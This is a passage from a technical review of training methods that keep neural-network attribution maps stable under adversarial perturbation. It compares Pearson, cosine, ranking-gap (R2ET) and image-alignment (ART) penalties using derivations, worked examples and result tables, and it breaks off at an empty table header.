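Most people who read an attribution map look only at its highest-scoring features, and it is common to keep the top $k$ features and discard their scores (*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, 2025). Top-$k$ intersection and Kendall's tau also depend only on the ranking. RAR penalises the size of attributions, which can be a poor guide to how the ranking changed. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares two altered maps of the same image. One is 0.10 from the original map in the 2-norm and keeps 92% of its top 50 pixels, while the other is closer, at 0.07, but keeps only 36%.

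Training on tau directly would remove the mismatch, but gradient descent cannot optimize it. Suppose three features have scores (1.00, 0.99, 0.10). Raising the second score by 0.005 doesn't change the ranking, so tau stays at 1. Raising it by 0.02 reverses the first two features, and tau jumps to 1/3. The derivative of tau is zero except at such jumps, where it is undefined, so it doesn't show how to change the weights. Top-$k$ intersection has the same problem. Researchers have therefore looked for smooth quantities that rise and fall roughly as the ranking measures do.

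### Pearson correlation

The general framework of Ivankay and colleagues, FAR, accepts any smooth measure of how much two maps differ. For their own training methods they chose the Pearson correlation $\rho$, which subtracts each map's mean score and then takes the cosine of the angle between the two maps. They turn it into a loss that runs from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for opposite ones:

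$$\mathrm{PCL} = 1 - \frac{\rho + 1}{2}$$

Adversarial attributional training (AAT) adds the worst value of this loss to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big\{\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde x - x\|_\infty<\varepsilon} \mathrm{PCL}\big[\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x),\, \mathrm{IG}(x)\big]\Big\}$$

A second version, AdvAAT, moves the classification loss inside the maximum:

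$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\tilde x - x\|_\infty<\varepsilon} \Big\{\ell(\tilde x,y;\theta) + \lambda\, \mathrm{PCL}\big[\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x),\, \mathrm{IG}(x)\big]\Big\}$$

Both maps use a black baseline, so AAT, unlike RAR, compares the maps that people actually look at.

In the earlier example of two changes with the same 1-norm, the Pearson loss is 0.005 for the change that keeps the order and 0.107 for the swap, about twenty times as much.

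AAT searches for the worst perturbation by running IFIA to increase the Pearson loss. AdvAAT uses a variant that adds the classification loss and allows the predicted label to change. Ivankay and colleagues use softplus only where the search needs a second derivative of ReLU, and compute the maps on the unmodified ReLU network. The training signal is therefore based on the real network's maps, although the search direction is still approximate.

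FAR also puts older methods into a common form. The table includes Singh and colleagues' attributional robustness training (ART), which aligns the input gradient with the image.

| Method | Where the classification loss sits | Map | Measure of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Inside the maximum | None, since $\lambda = 0$ | None |
| IG-NORM | Outside | IG with the clean image as baseline | 1-norm |
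| IG-SUM-NORM | Inside | IG with the clean image as baseline | 1-norm |
| ART | Outside | Gradient–image alignment for the true class minus that for the runner-up | $\log(1+e^{-\text{sum of the map}})$ |
| AAT | Outside | IG with a black baseline | Pearson loss |
| AdvAAT | Inside | IG with a black baseline | Pearson loss |

ART fits the framework of Ivankay and colleagues only loosely. To recover ART, they replace the clean map with zeros, so the penalty no longer compares a clean map with an attacked one. The framework allows other targets, such as an expert-drawn map, but their experiments use the clean map for AAT and AdvAAT.

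### Cosine similarity and what it proves about tau

Wang and Kong object that Pearson correlation is unstable when a map's scores are nearly equal. Take the map (1.00, 1.01, 1.02). Adding (0.02, 0, −0.02) gives (1.02, 1.01, 1.00), whose Pearson correlation with the original is −1. Subtracting the same vector gives a correlation of +1. Tiny changes can therefore move the loss from one extreme to the other, which makes training harder. But Kendall's tau also moves between −1 and +1 here, because the first change reverses the whole ranking. Cosine similarity stays at 0.9999 after the first change, so in this case it is stable because it doesn't detect the reversal.

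Their case for cosine similarity rests on a simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, they compared one fixed vector of 10,000 entries with a thousand random ones. Tau rose with cosine similarity, while its relation to Pearson correlation was more scattered.

The theorem concerns a clean map $Y$ and two attacked maps $X$ and $X'$, none with negative scores. Suppose a series of steps leads from $X$ to $X'$, each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one, and no step raises the cosine similarity to $Y$. Then

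$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

where the average runs over random clean maps that meet the cosine condition.

The proof takes one step at a time. Swapping scores $p$ and $q$ leaves the length of the map unchanged, so the cosine falls exactly when

$$(x_p - x_q)(y_p - y_q) > 0$$

So $X$ ranked the two features in the same order as $Y$ before the swap. The swap breaks that agreement, which lowers tau. For this kind of step, the result holds for every individual clean map.

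When a score shrinks, the result holds only on average. If $x_1$ shrinks until it drops just below $x_2$, tau falls if the clean map ranks feature 1 higher and rises if it ranks feature 2 higher. The cosine condition guarantees only that $y_1 \ge K y_2$ for some positive $K$, which may be less than 1, so the clean map may rank either feature higher. Wang and Kong show that tau falls with a probability of at least one half, assuming that $y_1$ is at least as likely as $y_2$ to be the larger score. This would be true if all pixels' scores followed the same distribution. They also assume that a suitable series of steps exists. In simulations with up to ten features, they found one at least 80% of the time.

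Training compares one clean map with one attacked map, and a result about averages gives no protection there. Let the clean map be (1.00, 0.99, 0.10), and consider two attacked maps:

| Attacked map | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau | Top-1 intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 1.00, 0.10) | 0.99995 | 0.9998 | 1/3 | 0% |
| (0.99, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.952 | 0.841 | 1 | 100% |

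The second attacked map is the first with one score shrunk, which the theorem permits. It ranks every feature correctly, while the first map has the wrong feature on top. Yet the second map has the lower cosine similarity, so a penalty of one minus the cosine is nearly a thousand times larger for it. Pearson correlation is also lower for the second map. Both measures depend on how far scores move, but a very small movement can reverse two scores that are nearly tied.

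### The cosine penalty in training

Wang and Kong's integrated gradient regulariser (IGR) adds the cosine term to an adversarial training loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\tilde x, y;\theta) + \lambda\big(1 - \cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x))\big)\Big]$$

They want both terms because the cosine depends only on a map's direction, not its length. If the baseline's score is zero, completeness means that the attributions add up to the class score. If no attribution is negative, the map's length cannot exceed that score, so a long map implies a high score for the correct class. The adversarial loss is meant to keep the map long, and the cosine term to keep its direction stable. Real IG maps contain negative attributions, so this argument is only a heuristic.

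To save time, Wang and Kong reuse the perturbation that adversarial training has already found instead of searching for the one that most changes the map. That perturbation is designed to raise the classification loss or change the network's output, so the network never trains against a perturbation designed to change the attribution map.

They tested IGR with three adversarial training methods: standard adversarial training, TRADES (which also penalises differences between the clean and perturbed outputs), and MART (which gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong). In the most useful comparison, they added either the Pearson or the cosine penalty to TRADES. The attack is a 200-step IFIA, with $k = 100$ for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and $k = 1{,}000$ for CIFAR-10. Each table cell gives top-$k$ intersection and tau.

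| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 36.4%, 0.21 | 57.0%, 0.26 | 78.3%, 0.69 |
| TRADES with Pearson penalty | 52.0%, 0.43 | 79.2%, 0.58 | 71.3%, 0.52 |
| TRADES with cosine penalty | 56.1%, 0.45 | 80.6%, 0.66 | 80.3%, 0.69 |

The cosine penalty performed best on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the Pearson penalty left the maps less stable than TRADES alone. But the gain from the cosine penalty on CIFAR-10 was only two percentage points, with almost no change in tau. The cosine penalty also didn't help every method, although Wang and Kong suggest in their summary that it did. It lowered the top-100 intersection from 34.4% to 33.4% with standard adversarial training on MNIST, and from 58.6% to 58.0% with MART on Fashion-MNIST.

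Their analysis of which hidden units switch on or off offers a partial explanation. For a network with one hidden layer, random Gaussian weights and images of low contrast, Wang and Kong derive

$$\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x), \mathrm{IG}(\tilde x)) \approx \frac{P(\text{unit on for both } x \text{ and } \tilde x)}{\sqrt{P(\text{on for } x)\,P(\text{on for } \tilde x)}}$$

Raising the cosine should therefore make the same units respond to both images. In the trained networks, the quantity on the right rose most for TRADES, which also ended up with the most stable maps. In the two cases where top-$k$ intersection fell, that quantity rose only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 and from 0.67 to 0.69.

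### Distances that shrink without any map improving

Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, work with input gradients instead of IG and find another fault in distance penalties. Earlier methods tried to reduce the 2-norm of the change in the gradient of the class score $g_y$:

$$\Gamma^{\ell_2}(x,\delta) = \|\nabla g_y(x+\delta) - \nabla g_y(x)\|_2$$

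Software rescales a map before displaying it, so viewers never see the gradients on their original scale. Multiplying all the weights and biases in a network's last layer by 0.1 shrinks every class score, the gradients and the penalty tenfold. The predicted class and the rescaled maps stay the same. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without making any map more stable. The classification loss partly discourages this, since smaller scores mean less confident predictions.

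Joo and colleagues show this in a small two-layer network trained with a regulariser favouring less confident predictions. The distance between the gradients at two nearby points shrank, but mainly because the gradients themselves became smaller, and they still pointed in very different directions.

The cosine version does not have this fault:

$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta) = \tfrac12\big(1 - \cos(\nabla g_y(x+\delta),\, \nabla g_y(x))\big)$$

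For a perturbation of small length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the unit vector $u$, they prove the bound

$$\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\varepsilon u) \le \frac{\varepsilon\,\|H(x)\|_F + O(\varepsilon^2)}{\|\nabla g_y(x+\varepsilon u)\|_2}$$

where $\|H\|_F$ is the overall size of the Hessian. The direction of the gradient is stable if the curvature is small compared with the gradient. A penalty on the Hessian alone can succeed by shrinking both, which leaves the ratio where it was.

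Using cosine similarity alone also has problems. A network could keep the gradient's direction constant within the budget while its length shrinks towards zero at the boundary, and the direction could flip just beyond it. With a large weight on the cosine term, Joo and colleagues also saw maps break down completely and highlight the edges in every image, regardless of which features the network was using, which made the maps extremely stable but useless. Mehrpanah and colleagues similarly warn that a model may reach its highest attribution robustness only once its accuracy has collapsed to chance.

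The final method uses both terms:

$$L_{CE}(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\lambda_{\cos}\Gamma^{\cos}(x,\delta) + \lambda_{\ell_2}\Gamma^{\ell_2}(x,\delta)\big]$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\delta$ is a random perturbation, drawn anew at each training step from the cube that the budget allows. Because the method doesn't search for a worst case, it needs little enough compute to run on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where training took about five times as long as ordinary training. Its aim is weaker, though, since the average change can be small even when the largest change is large.

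Joo and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack designed to make the map look like a picture frame. They then rebuilt each image from a blank one, adding pixels in the order the attacked map ranked them. As they added pixels, they recorded the probability the network gave the correct class, and they averaged these probabilities. The average is higher when the ranking still reflects what the network uses.

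| Training of a ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.7% | 29.8% |
| Hessian penalty | 38.3% | 33.6% |
| 2-norm penalty | 43.3% | 35.4% |
| 2-norm and cosine penalties | 48.9% | 37.0% |

The combined method lowered accuracy by one percentage point on each dataset. The 2-norm penalty alone produced about two thirds of the gain on CIFAR-10, so it helped considerably in practice despite its fault. The combination also scored highest on similarity under random noise, but this is weaker evidence because the score was itself a cosine similarity and they chose each method's settings to maximise it. They measured neither top-$k$ intersection nor tau. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) later retested the method in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*.

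### Widening the gap between the top features and the rest

None of these losses takes account of how close two features were to changing places. Chen, Guo and colleagues make that the centre of their method. Let $I_i(x)$ be the input gradient for feature $i$, and number the features from highest to lowest in the clean map. The gap between features $i$ and $j$ is

$$h(x,i,j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$$

For $i<j$ the gap starts out positive, and an attack reverses the pair when it makes the gap negative.

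They first define a pair's "thickness" as the probability that it keeps its order at a random point on the line from $x$ to a perturbed copy $x'$. This is again a step function that gradient descent can't use. Replacing the step with a smooth sigmoid curve might help, but they worried that its gradient would vanish. They chose to average the gap itself:

$$\Theta(x,i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big((1-t)x + t x',\, i,\, j\big)\,dt\right]$$

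The thickness of the top $k$ is the average of $\Theta$ over all pairs of a top-$k$ feature and a feature outside the top $k$, so swaps within the top $k$ don't count. In the example (1.00, 0.99, 0.10), swapping the order of the first two features doesn't matter for $k=2$, but it is the main risk for $k=1$ because their scores differ by only 0.01.

Computing $\Theta$ takes many gradients for each image, so Chen, Guo and colleagues derive a lower bound that needs only the clean image:

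$$\Theta(x,i,j) \ge h(x,i,j) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|_2$$

$H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that describes how $I_i$ changes with the input. The first term is the gap the attacker has to close, and the second reflects how fast a perturbation can close it. The derivation assumes the gradient changes linearly, so the bound is approximate unless the budget is small.

The training method, R2ET, raises the gaps and lowers the curvature:

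$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{cls} - \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x,i,j) + \lambda_2\|H(x)\|_2\Big]$$

There is no correct ranking to aim for, so each training step is meant to preserve the ranking from the previous step. The double sum takes little compute because it reduces to a weighted sum of the gradients, with a weight of $n-k$ for each top-$k$ gradient and $-k$ for every other gradient. R2ET estimates the Hessian term from the difference between two gradients. In total, R2ET adds two backward passes to each step and doesn't require a search for an attack.

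A later paper by the same group shows why gap and curvature belong together. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, prove that no pair changes order as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \min_{i,j}\frac{h(x,i,j)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|_2}$$

If the denominator is 0.5 for the two leading features in the example, a gap of 0.01 keeps the ranking safe against perturbations of length up to 0.02. Widening the gap to 0.20 raises that limit to 0.40. The danger in the first case is visible from the gap before anyone has attacked the image, but would hardly affect cosine similarity.

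Chen, Guo and colleagues don't train on this ratio because the second derivatives in the denominator make training unstable. R2ET's loss treats the numerator and denominator as separate terms and measures curvature only at the clean image, so a low loss doesn't certify any particular radius. The loss also has a scaling problem like the one Joo and colleagues found in the 2-norm. Doubling every gradient doubles the gaps and the Hessian but leaves the ranking and the safe radius unchanged.

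The sum over pairs has a weakness too. Lowering the third score in the example from 0.10 to 0 raises the total gap for $k=1$ from 0.91 to 1.01 but does not widen the gap between the pair at risk. A variant called R2ET-mm addresses this by using only the $k$ pairs with the smallest gaps between the top $k$ and the rest.

### How well the gap objective works

Chen, Guo and colleagues attacked each network in two ways, one designed to shrink the sum of the gaps and the other to maximise the 2-norm distance between the maps. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks with 6,555 features, the distance attack left 81.1% of an ordinarily trained network's top 50 features in place, but the gap attack left only 45.5%. A defence tested only against a distance attack may therefore look better at keeping the top features in place than it is.

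The table gives top-$k$ intersection under the gap attack. $k$ is 8 for Bank, a tabular dataset of customer records with 18 features, and 50 for the other datasets.

| Training | Bank | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Hessian penalty only | 78.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
| Gaps only, all pairs | 100.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% |
| Gaps only, closest pairs | 95.8% | 81.6% | 77.7% | 64.2% |
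| R2ET | 80.4% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| R2ET-mm | 75.1% | 85.3% | 78.0% | 58.8% |

On the two image datasets, the best version of R2ET beats a plain Hessian penalty by less than one percentage point, so most of the benefit for images is available without a ranking objective. The gap term matters much more on ADHD, where it adds 13 points to the Hessian penalty, and on Bank, where it works perfectly by itself. On Bank, adding the Hessian penalty to the gap term leaves the maps less stable than ordinary training does. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest that wide gaps are easy to maintain when there are few features, and that reducing curvature then narrows them. They recommend the gap term alone for small feature sets and both terms for large ones.

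On CIFAR-10, without a Hessian penalty, using only the closest pairs instead of all pairs raised the intersection from 67.3% to 77.7%. This would make sense if the full sum included many pairs that were never at risk. On ADHD, though, full R2ET did much better with all pairs. No version of R2ET was best on every dataset. On COMPAS, a table of criminal-justice records, replacing ReLU with softplus gave 99.5%, higher than any version of R2ET. Chen, Guo and colleagues attribute such results to training on a substitute for thickness instead of thickness itself.

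Thickness predicted which inputs were hard to attack. For a network trained with R2ET on COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of attack steps before a feature first fell out of the top $k$, compared with 0.06 for the Hessian norm. This supports using the gap to measure vulnerability, even where training on it adds little benefit.

A network could also keep a stable ranking of features that it barely uses. To check this, Chen, Guo and colleagues removed features in the order of importance given by the maps until the prediction changed. On MNIST, this took 18% of the features for R2ET and 37% for ordinary training, so R2ET's maps were the better guide to what the network relied on. On Adult, a table of census records, it took 32% for R2ET and 24% for ordinary training, so ordinary training's maps were the better guide.

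R2ET can also start from a network that is already trained. Retraining an ordinary network with the gap term alone for at most ten epochs, and stopping if its rankings drifted too far from the originals, gave 100% on both Adult and Bank.

### Soft rankings

Two papers suggest that training can use a ranking directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) replaces sorting with a smooth approximation that gives each region of an image a soft position in the ranking, then builds soft top-$k$ masks from the result. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) adds random noise to the scores and samples the top $k$ in a way that lets gradients through. Both methods train a model that produces attribution maps. The second method leaves the classifier being explained unchanged, so the classifier's gradients are as easy to manipulate as before.

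In principle, FAR could use either technique to measure difference, since it requires only a smooth measure. But smoothness has a drawback here too. In *Learn to Rank*, the closer two regions' scores are, the blurrier the soft mask. A soft ranking would then give the least clear order for the pairs that an attacker can most easily reverse.

Some maps have no reliable order to protect at those ranks. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study attribution methods whose scores vary randomly from run to run. They use how well the scores separate to work out how far down the list the ranking remains reliable. A similar test could help choose $k$ for R2ET, which otherwise fixes one value for a whole dataset, even though one image may have three clearly leading features and another thirty.

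## Why would making the gradient resemble the image keep it stable?

The penalties on integrated gradients and on rankings are meant to preserve whatever map a network has, while other losses prescribe what the map should look like. In ART, Singh and colleagues use the image as the target. An attacker can change the image only slightly, so a gradient that follows the image can change only slightly too. They chose this target because adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that resemble the image. Earlier theory had explored this link in settings that *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) calls MNIST-scale.

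A made-up extreme case shows how resembling the image could keep the gradient stable. The score $f(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$ has the gradient $\nabla f(x) = x$, an exact copy of the image. If an attacker changes the image by 1% of its length, the gradient also changes by 1%. But this score measures only how bright the image is, so it can't be used to tell a dog from a cat. ART has to bring the gradient close to the image while keeping the network able to classify images.

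### The bound on gradient change

Let $g(x)$ be the input gradient of the true class's score. Singh and colleagues start by adding and subtracting the image:

$$g(x+\delta) - g(x) = \big[g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\big] - \big[g(x) - x\big] + \delta$$

Each bracket is the difference between a gradient and its own image. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The clean image also lies within the budget, so neither bracket can be longer than the largest such difference there:

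$$\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \le 2\max_{\delta}\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\| + \max_\delta\|\delta\|$$

If the gradient stays close to the image throughout the budget, it cannot change much.

A gradient can be stable without resembling the image. The linear score $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$ has the gradient $(3,-1)$ everywhere, so no attack can change it. But at $x = (0,1)$ the distance between gradient and image is $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, so the bound is above 7.2. Training that lowers the bound would therefore alter this network even though its maps are already perfectly stable.

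The derivation also works with any reference picture $r(x)$ in place of the image, with the change in $r$ as the last term of the inequality. Using the same picture for every input gives a better guarantee, because the last term is zero, although every explanation would then look the same. An all-black reference gives a bound of $2\max\|g\|$, which holds for any network. ART's bound can improve on that only if the gradient is closer to the image than to zero. A 32 × 32 colour image whose pixels average 0.5 has a length of at least 27.7. If the gradient has length 1 for every perturbation within the budget, ART's bound is above 53, but the gradient cannot change by more than 2.

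### From the bound to the loss

Singh and colleagues replace the Euclidean distance with cosine distance, $1 - \cos(g, x)$, rather than minimising this bound directly, because gradients and images differ in scale. They justify this by showing that the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance. The triangle inequality therefore still applies once both the gradient and the image have length 1.

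The resulting guarantee is weak unless the alignment is very close. Suppose the cosine between gradient and image is at least 0.9 for every perturbation within the budget. Each bracket then has length at most $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. Ignoring the small change in the image, the clean and altered gradients could be 0.89 apart, which is a cosine of 0.6. At an alignment of 0.5, the bound reaches 2, the largest possible distance between two unit vectors, and so places no constraint on the gradients.

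The final loss also involves a wrong class. It is a triplet loss, which pulls an anchor towards a positive example and away from a negative one. The anchor is the image, the positive example is the true class's gradient $g^y$, and the negative example is the gradient $g^{i^*}$ of the wrong class with the highest score:

$$L_{attr} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big[\cos(g^{i^*},x) - \cos(g^y,x)\big]\Big)$$

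The margin is soft, meaning the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two cosines widens, instead of stopping at a fixed gap. The loss ranges from 0.13, when the true-class gradient points in the same direction as the image and the other gradient points in the opposite direction, to 2.13, when the two gradients are swapped.

The loss depends only on the gap between the true-class and runner-up cosines, which further weakens its connection to the bound. Cosines of 0.9 for the true class and 0.5 for the runner-up give a loss of 0.51. Cosines of 0.1 and −0.5 give a lower loss, 0.44, even though the true-class gradient is nearly unrelated to the image and the bound guarantees nothing.

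Singh and colleagues added the negative example because it improved their results, but it also blocks a shortcut to stable maps. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss. This is because the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. For example, adding $\tfrac{c}{2}\|x\|^2$ to every score adds $c\,x$ to every gradient. With a large $c$, the map for every class becomes a stable copy of the image, whatever features decide the prediction.

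As both cosines approach 1, the triplet loss returns to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whereas a loss based on the true-class cosine alone would fall to its minimum. Other shared functions can still lower the triplet loss. For example, at $x = (1,0)$, let the gradient be $(1,1)$ for the true class and $(0,1)$ for the other class. Subtracting $0.5x_1 + x_2$ from both scores changes the gradients to $(0.5,0)$ and $(-0.5,0)$, which brings the loss to its minimum without changing any prediction.

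### The algorithm and its ablations

The published version of the paper gives the full objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{CE}(x+\delta,y) + \lambda L_{attr}(x+\delta,y)\big],\qquad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\varepsilon} L_{attr}(x+\delta,y)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. For each batch, Singh and colleagues do the following:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, usually 8/255 per pixel.
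2. Take three PGD steps of 1.5/255 in the direction that raises $L_{attr}$.
3. Find the wrong class with the highest score. Compute its gradient and the true class's gradient at the altered image, with softplus ($\beta = 50$) in place of ReLU.
4. Add $\lambda = 0.5$ times $L_{attr}$ to the cross-entropy of the altered image, which uses the ordinary ReLU network, and update the weights.

Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 4.5/255, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the budget can't reach the other. More steps made little difference in their tests. Raising $\lambda$ to about 0.75 made the maps more stable. Beyond that, the gain levelled off and accuracy on clean images fell. Raising $\beta$ helped at first and then hurt, which fits the trade-off between a close match to ReLU and usable second derivatives.

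The choice of perturbation mattered much more. When they searched for images that raised the cross-entropy as well as $L_{attr}$, top-100 intersection on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 74.2%. They also compared different objectives on the same dataset:

| Objective | Top-100 intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gradient | 74.8% | 0.71 |
| Euclidean distance from gradient to image | 68.4% | 0.70 |
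| Cosine distance from gradient to image | 91.3% | 0.89 |
| Triplet loss, least likely class as negative | 90.8% | 0.83 |
| Triplet loss, strongest wrong class as negative | 92.9% | 0.92 |

The objective closest to the bound, which minimizes the Euclidean distance between the gradient and the image, did worst. Switching to cosine distance added 23 percentage points, and the triplet loss added less than two more. The derivation is therefore a poor explanation of why ART works.

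The table also doesn't show how much the image contributes. The objective that penalises change in the gradient uses an ordinary distance, which training can reduce just by shrinking the gradients. A fairer baseline would use the cosine between the clean and altered gradients, as Joo and colleagues later did, but the table doesn't include one. Much of the gain may come from using cosine distance, whatever the target is.

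### Black pixels and dark objects

Ivankay and colleagues object that ART sets no target for the gradient at black pixels, because the cosine's numerator multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel's value, which is zero for black. Sarkar and colleagues object that ART moves attribution away from the right object when that object is darker than its surroundings or when the image has bright pixels elsewhere.

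A two-pixel example separates these objections. Let the image be $x = (1,0)$, one white pixel and one black, and let the gradient be $g = (1,5)$. Then

$$\cos(g,x) = \frac{1\times1 + 5\times0}{\sqrt{1^2+5^2}\times 1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{26}} \approx 0.20$$

Reducing the 5 to 0 raises the cosine to 1, because the black pixel contributes nothing to the numerator while its gradient lengthens $g$ in the denominator. So ART's target for the true-class gradient on a black pixel is zero.

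This strengthens Sarkar and colleagues' objection. Suppose a bright background pixel has the value 1 and a dark object pixel has the value 0.1. The cosine between the gradient and the image is highest when the background's gradient is ten times the object's. A network that recognises the object by its darkness might have a gradient of 0 for the background and −1 for the object, since brightening the object would lower the score. The cosine of that gradient with the image is −0.10, so ART would push the network to attribute the class to the background instead.

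How pixels are coded affects which objects get small gradients. Singh and colleagues define images on a scale from 0 to 1, but they normalise CIFAR-10 by its mean and standard deviation for training. If the loss uses the normalised values, black pixels are negative and average greys are near zero. The loss would then favour small gradients on grey objects and large negative gradients on dark ones, which a saliency map displays as important.

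Ivankay and colleagues tried a similar change on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where ART had done worse than their own methods. Rescaling the pixels to run from −1 to 1 changes the target in the two-pixel example from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1)$, even though the picture is the same. In their experiments, the change barely improved the maps' stability. They correctly conclude that the method depends on an arbitrary choice of input range. But if missing targets on black pixels had caused ART's weak results, rescaling should have helped more.

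Another cause they suggest is that the class score levels off on white strokes, where ART encourages large gradients. The size of the perturbation budget may matter too. The MNIST budget was 0.3 per pixel, so a perturbation of all 784 pixels can have a Euclidean length of 8.4, while a typical digit image has a length of only about 9. Even a gradient that copied the altered digit perfectly could therefore change a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget allows a perturbation length of only about 1.7, while the images have lengths of around 28 or more.

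### Edges and teachers as targets

Other targets avoid some of these problems. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, use cosine similarity to align the class gradient with the image's edges. They compute the edges by squaring the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness and adding them, so a black cat on snow has the same outline as a white cat on coal. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the edges either.

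Networks don't develop such maps by default. In a vision transformer trained ordinarily on ImageNet, the correlation between the logarithms of saliency and edge strength was −0.45, so its gradients were largest in flat regions. After training with the edge loss, the correlation was +0.61. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether predictions became more robust, but didn't test whether the maps withstood attribution attacks. The maps' resistance to those attacks would also depend on how much an attacker can alter the edges, according to the general form of ART's bound.

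Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations*, repeat the dark-object objection and take the target from a second network, called the teacher. They add a penalty on the squared distance between the two networks' gradients:

$$L_{diff} = \|\nabla f_{student}(x) - \nabla f_{teacher}(x)\|_2^2$$

The main teacher is an adversarially trained network. Adding the penalty to ART raised top-$k$ intersection from 79.8% to 87.0% on flower photographs and from 92.0% to 93.6% on traffic signs.

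The penalty's effect depends on how the teacher was trained. When Gali and colleagues added their penalty to RAR on Fashion-MNIST, an adversarially trained teacher raised the intersection from 72.1% to 73.5%, but an ordinarily trained one lowered it to 64.5%. They also propose a score that multiplies a map's stability by its similarity to an adversarially trained network's map. This score favors students of such a teacher, so it is more informative that these students also scored higher when the reference was the object itself, separated from the background by a brightness threshold.

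### Concentrating the map without saying where

Sarkar and colleagues specify how concentrated the map should be but not which pixels it should highlight. They reason that an object usually fills a small part of an image, so the true class's map should concentrate on a few pixels. The map for the runner-up class, the wrong class with the highest probability, should spread evenly over the whole image.

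Their contrastive regulariser first applies a softmax across the pixels of each IG map, so that the scores become positive shares that add up to 1. Let $P_y$ be the result for the true class, $P_{i^*}$ for the runner-up, and $U$ the uniform distribution, which gives every pixel the same share. The regulariser is

$$L_{CACR} = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{i^*}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_y)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For four pixels with shares of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), its value relative to the uniform distribution is 0.43. If the runner-up's map is even, the regulariser is −0.43. In their appendix, Sarkar and colleagues assume that this term is never negative to connect their loss to adversarial training, but it is negative whenever the true class has the more concentrated map.

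The softmax limits how strong this term can be. For one pixel's share to be seven times another's, their attributions must differ by $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. But Sarkar and colleagues attribute the class probability, so by completeness the attributions sum to at most 1. If none are negative, the divergence for an MNIST image of 784 pixels cannot exceed 0.001. Negative attributions allow a larger divergence, but the shares stay close to uniform unless individual pixels have very large attributions.

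The weighted change regulariser addresses their complaint that RAR treats important and unimportant pixels alike. Let $A_i$ be pixel $i$'s attribution in the clean image and $\Delta A_i$ the change under attack:

$$L_{WACR} = \sum_{i:\;\text{signs differ}} |\Delta A_i| \;+ \sum_{i:\;\text{signs agree}} |A_i\,\Delta A_i|$$

When an attack weakens a pixel's attribution, the change and the original score have opposite signs, and the whole change counts. If the attack strengthens the attribution, the signs agree and the change counts in proportion to the original score. Sarkar and colleagues see strengthening as mostly harmless, but worse on a pixel that was already important.

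This weighting keeps the scores of important pixels from falling but does little to stop those of unimportant pixels from rising. Suppose a clean map has scores of (0.40, 0.01). If the first score drops to 0.30, the order stays the same and the penalty is 0.10. If the second score instead rises to 0.51, it becomes the highest, but the penalty is only $0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.005$. This conflicts with one of the observations that motivated the method, that maps become fragile when low-scoring pixels change more than high-scoring ones.

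The training loss is the cross-entropy of an attacked image plus both regularisers, each with a weight of 1. To find that image, Sarkar and colleagues maximise the cross-entropy plus the 1-norm of the loss's IG, much as RAR does. They leave the contrastive regulariser out of the search because it would require IG for another class at every step.

They then removed or changed parts of the method. Each cell gives median top-$k$ intersection and Kendall's tau under attack.

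| Version | Flower | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
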